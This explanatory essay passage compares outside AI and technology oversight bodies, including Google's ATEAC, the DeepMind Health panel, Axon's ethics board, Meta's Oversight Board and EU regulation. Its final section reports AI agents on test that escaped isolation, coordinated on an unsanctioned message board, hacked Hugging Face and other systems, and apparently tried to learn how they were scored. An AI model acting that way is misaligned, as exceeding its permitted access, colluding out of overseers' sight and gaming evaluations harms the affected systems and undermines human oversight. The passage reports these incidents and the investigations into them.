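The council's weakness made it easy for Google to dissolve. No product was waiting for the members' approval, no rule stopped Google from dismissing them, and many of the outsiders who might have defended an independent check on the company did not think the council was one. But its weak powers do not explain the employees' revolt, because the employees did not ask Google to give it more authority. A veto over Google's projects would have given James more influence and her opponents more reason to fight her appointment.

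Google's handling connects the two events. Less than a year after the revolt over Maven, it appointed the head of a prominent conservative campaigning group without publicly making a case for choosing her, and then had little to offer when employees objected. Closing the council was probably its least damaging remaining option, though that judgement partly assumes motives that Google has never confirmed.

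## Have other outside bodies done better?

Several outside bodies completed work for technology companies, and some changed what the company did. Most still depended on the company for their members, information and existence.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates such a body. These choices suggest five questions for comparing ATEAC with the others: who picks the members, what the members may see, whether they may publish, whether the company must comply, and who can abolish the body.

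They consider the first appointments particularly important because a bad choice can threaten the whole board, and they cite Google's council as an example. They suggest that a separate formation committee with enough time and expertise will often be the best way to choose the first members. They also warn that outsiders see only what is public and what the company decides to share, so managers can withhold facts, delay them or hide them in long documents. A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding on a company, but the worst legal consequence of refusing to comply is liability for breach of contract.

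A board without such a contract can still pressure a company by publishing its advice, and its members can resign publicly. Schuett and colleagues treat Alessandro Acquisti's withdrawal from ATEAC as a protest of this kind, which goes further than anything he said.

### The right-to-be-forgotten council

Google had run one outside council before ATEAC, with a much narrower task. In May 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that people could ask search engines to remove links to certain personal information about them, and Google asked a council to advise it on how to comply. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google's Advisory Council* (2014) lists Floridi, later a member of ATEAC, and Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, as members. The council had eight outside members and two Google executives, chairman Eric Schmidt and chief legal officer David Drummond.

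The outsiders received only their expenses and signed no contract or non-disclosure agreement, according to The Next Web's *Google’s advisory committee says no to global right to be forgotten* (2015). One of them, Sylvie Kauffmann of the newspaper *Le Monde*, acknowledged that there was "of course a public relations dimension to the exercise". She also said Google had promised the members total independence, as Fortune's *Google hosts meetings across Europe on privacy rights* (2014) reported. The French privacy regulator, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, declined Google's invitation to take part in the meetings because she thought it inappropriate for a regulator with enforcement powers.

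The council held meetings in seven European capitals, listed in Santa Clara University's *Revisiting the right to be forgotten*, and published a 44-page report in February 2015. According to Floridi (2015), in *Should You Have The Right To Be Forgotten On Google?*, the council advised Google to weigh four things when judging a request: the person's role in public life, the type of information, its source and its age. If Google approved a request, the council said, it should remove the link from all its European sites and notify the publisher of the page, who should have a way to challenge a bad decision.

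This advice was practical but left some of the hardest cases open. The German lawyer Härting (2015), in *Final Report by Advisory Council to Google on „Right to be Forgotten“*, found every criterion convincing but complained that the council had not ranked them. He asked what Google should do with a public health article containing false information, since the council counted the subject as a reason to keep the link and the falsehood as a reason to remove it.

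The members also disagreed in public. Floridi wanted links removed only from the Google site for the requester's country, because over 95 per cent of searches in Europe used local versions. He accepted the Europe-wide compromise and urged the others not to add dissents, but by Härting's count five of the eight outsiders did. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former German justice minister, wanted removal worldwide. Wales objected to any law that made a company the judge of free expression and privacy. For ATEAC, by contrast, Google had planned to publish only a summary of the discussions.

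It is harder to tell how much the council influenced Google. On the most disputed question, the majority endorsed Google's existing practice of removing links only from its European sites, so Google didn't have to accept unwelcome advice. SCL's *Google Advisory Council Reports on RtbF* (2015) stressed that the report had no legal standing. European privacy regulators had more effect. After discussions with them, Google went further than the majority had advised, announcing the change in *Adapting our approach to the European right to be forgotten*. It began hiding removed links on all its sites, including google.com, from people searching in the requester's country, according to eWeek's *Google Changes Approach to EU 'Right to Be Forgotten' Mandate*.

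The majority's advice held up fairly well on the legal question. In September 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019) that a search engine did not have to remove links from every version worldwide. The search engine did have to remove them from the versions for all member states and take measures to discourage people in the EU from finding the links on other versions. Floridi had seen a Google council argue, compromise and finish its work, which may help explain why he wanted to give ATEAC a chance.

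### The DeepMind Health panel

The best-equipped of Google's outside bodies reviewed DeepMind Health, the medical arm of DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind announced this panel of independent reviewers when it launched the health business in February 2016. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote that he had not known any of the members beforehand and had wanted critical people "to yell at us". Google later described similar criteria for ATEAC to Joanna Bryson.

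In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said it had "almost unfettered access" to the company's work. The nine reviewers set their own agenda, signed no non-disclosure agreement and could talk to the press at any time. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on outside experts without its approval. They were required only to publish an annual report.

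The panel's members used these freedoms to commission their own legal opinion on DeepMind's data arrangement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, and to hire specialists to test DeepMind's security. The Royal Free had given DeepMind patient data to test an app that alerts doctors and nurses to kidney injury. The UK's Information Commissioner ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law by doing so, and DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complex the rules were. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote that DeepMind had dealt with the minor security flaws the specialists found and had greatly improved its work with patients. The evidence for this progress comes mainly from the panel and the company, but they named particular faults and the steps DeepMind took to fix them.

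The arrangement became somewhat more formal in 2018. The reviewers proposed being paid £6,157 a year each, because they thought unpaid work could not last as the workload grew. They also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing findings outside the annual report. The panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would jointly nominate new reviewers, but a DeepMind executive would make the final decision.

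By then, the reviewers' main worry was DeepMind's relationship with its parent company, Alphabet. They asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could undo its commitments. They wanted DeepMind to publish its business model and specify what data could ever pass to the rest of Alphabet. They also recommended finding ways for voluntary promises to survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) promised to share ideas about the business model later and to clarify the contracts with hospitals, but did not directly answer the recommendation about decisions by the owners.

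Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that it was transferring its health business to Google, which ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. DeepMind said the panel was too focused on the UK and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. That was a reason to add reviewers from other countries, but not obviously a reason to have no panel. The panel had wide access and a record of criticism, but it could not protect itself from the change of control it had warned about. Google was recruiting Bryson for ATEAC by December 2018.

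### What Google did after ATEAC

Google promised to seek outside opinions in other ways, but it is not publicly known to have created another standing council to advise on its AI Principles. It can still consult experts privately or on single projects, though without a public list of members or regular reports that would let outsiders follow their advice.

ATEAC could not have stopped Google from dropping its AI principles' bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, because Google needed no outside body's consent. But a panel with the DeepMind reviewers' right to speak to the press could have asked Google for its reasons and told the public if it found them weak. The DeepMind panel had asked whether voluntary promises would last, and the 2025 change showed that the question was worth asking about Google as a whole.

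### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that lasted longer than Google's council. Axon's directors appointed the first members, and the company paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, according to Schuett and colleagues. The company also promised one or two public reports a year, Police Magazine reported at the launch. The board could only advise, but Axon's operating principles required the company to consult it.

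For several years this seemed to work. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. The members also valued learning what products Axon was considering, because they could warn the public and lawmakers before those products existed. These are the members' own claims, but The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) also links the board's work to Axon's decision on facial recognition.

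The relationship broke down over a drone armed with a Taser. The board spent more than a year on the idea, and in May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, the board also worked out what safeguards a trial would need. On 2 June, soon after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to place such drones in schools and other public places, linked to constant AI surveillance. The board had never considered this use. Its members had pleaded with Axon to hold back, and its chair, Barry Friedman, had urged chief executive Rick Smith to consult them first.

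Nine members resigned on 6 June. Schuett and colleagues put the board's size at eleven, but the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* gives twelve, which fits the vote. The nine wrote that they could accept Axon rejecting their advice, as it had before. They objected to the company rushing ahead without the consultation it had promised.

*Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reports that Axon halted the project the same day. The resignations had stopped the project, at least for a while, which the vote had failed to do. But members could resign only once, and Axon no longer had to deal with them afterwards. In September 2022 it introduced a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives, to look at a limited number of products each year. A year later The Markup found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website and that the new council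 had published none there. Axon was still exploring armed drones and had bought a company that made military drones, though it said it had no such product for sale.

The earlier success on facial recognition was also temporary. In December 2025 Axon began testing the technology on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, the Daily Herald reported. Friedman worried that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting. Smith called the trial early field research rather than a product launch.

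### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board the power to make binding rulings that overturn the company's decisions about what people may post. None of these other bodies had that power. When Schuett and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, they knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions.

They also describe the structure that supported this power. Meta paid money into a trust several years in advance, the trust funded a separate company, and that company contracted the board's members. A formation committee chose the first members. The board selected later ones, and the public could also suggest candidates. The board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year. Meta could not dismiss the members with a press statement, as Google did with ATEAC. But Meta appointed the trustees, and the board presumably could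 not continue in the same form if Meta stopped paying.

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore a post, but that power doesn't let it veto how Meta designs or releases an AI model. Individual posts suit binding rulings because there is a definite decision to uphold or reverse. ATEAC's planned work on a draft face recognition policy would have been harder to turn into an enforceable order.

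| Body | Who picked the members | What they could examine | Could they publish? | Did the company have to comply? | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEAC (2019) | Google | What Google brought to them | Google planned a summary | No | Google |
| Right-to-be-forgotten council (2014–15) | Google | Evidence from experts and the public | Yes, with dissents | No | Google; it finished its task |
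| DeepMind Health panel (2016–18) | DeepMind | Almost all of the unit's work | Yes, and speak to the press | No | DeepMind and its owner |
| Axon's ethics board (to 2022) | Axon, at first | Existing and planned products | Yes | No, but Axon had promised to consult it | Axon |
| Meta's Oversight Board (as of 2023) | A formation committee, then the board | Content cases it selected | Yes, but not its minutes | Yes, on content rulings | No one at will, but Meta supplied the money |

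### Trustees, investigators and regulators

Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics was good but that "law needs to be a backstop". By late 2026 some outsiders had legal powers over AI companies, or had investigated them in much more detail than ATEAC could have.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect a majority of its board of directors. The trustees may not directly own company stock. Fortune (October 2026) described these terms from the company's filing to go public, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* ATEAC could only advise Google's executives, whereas the trustees choose most of the directors to whom Anthropic's executives answer. However, the trustees influence any single product only indirectly, and the company's founders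 control just over half the votes on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

Outside investigators can examine what a company's systems have done. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. A council meeting four times a year to discuss policy probably would not have discovered this. But METR investigated after the break-in, and it has no legal power to make OpenAI open its records or change its practices.

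The European Commission has legal power, and no company appoints it or can dissolve it after a dispute with staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task) and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

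The reach of these powers is still unsettled. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.
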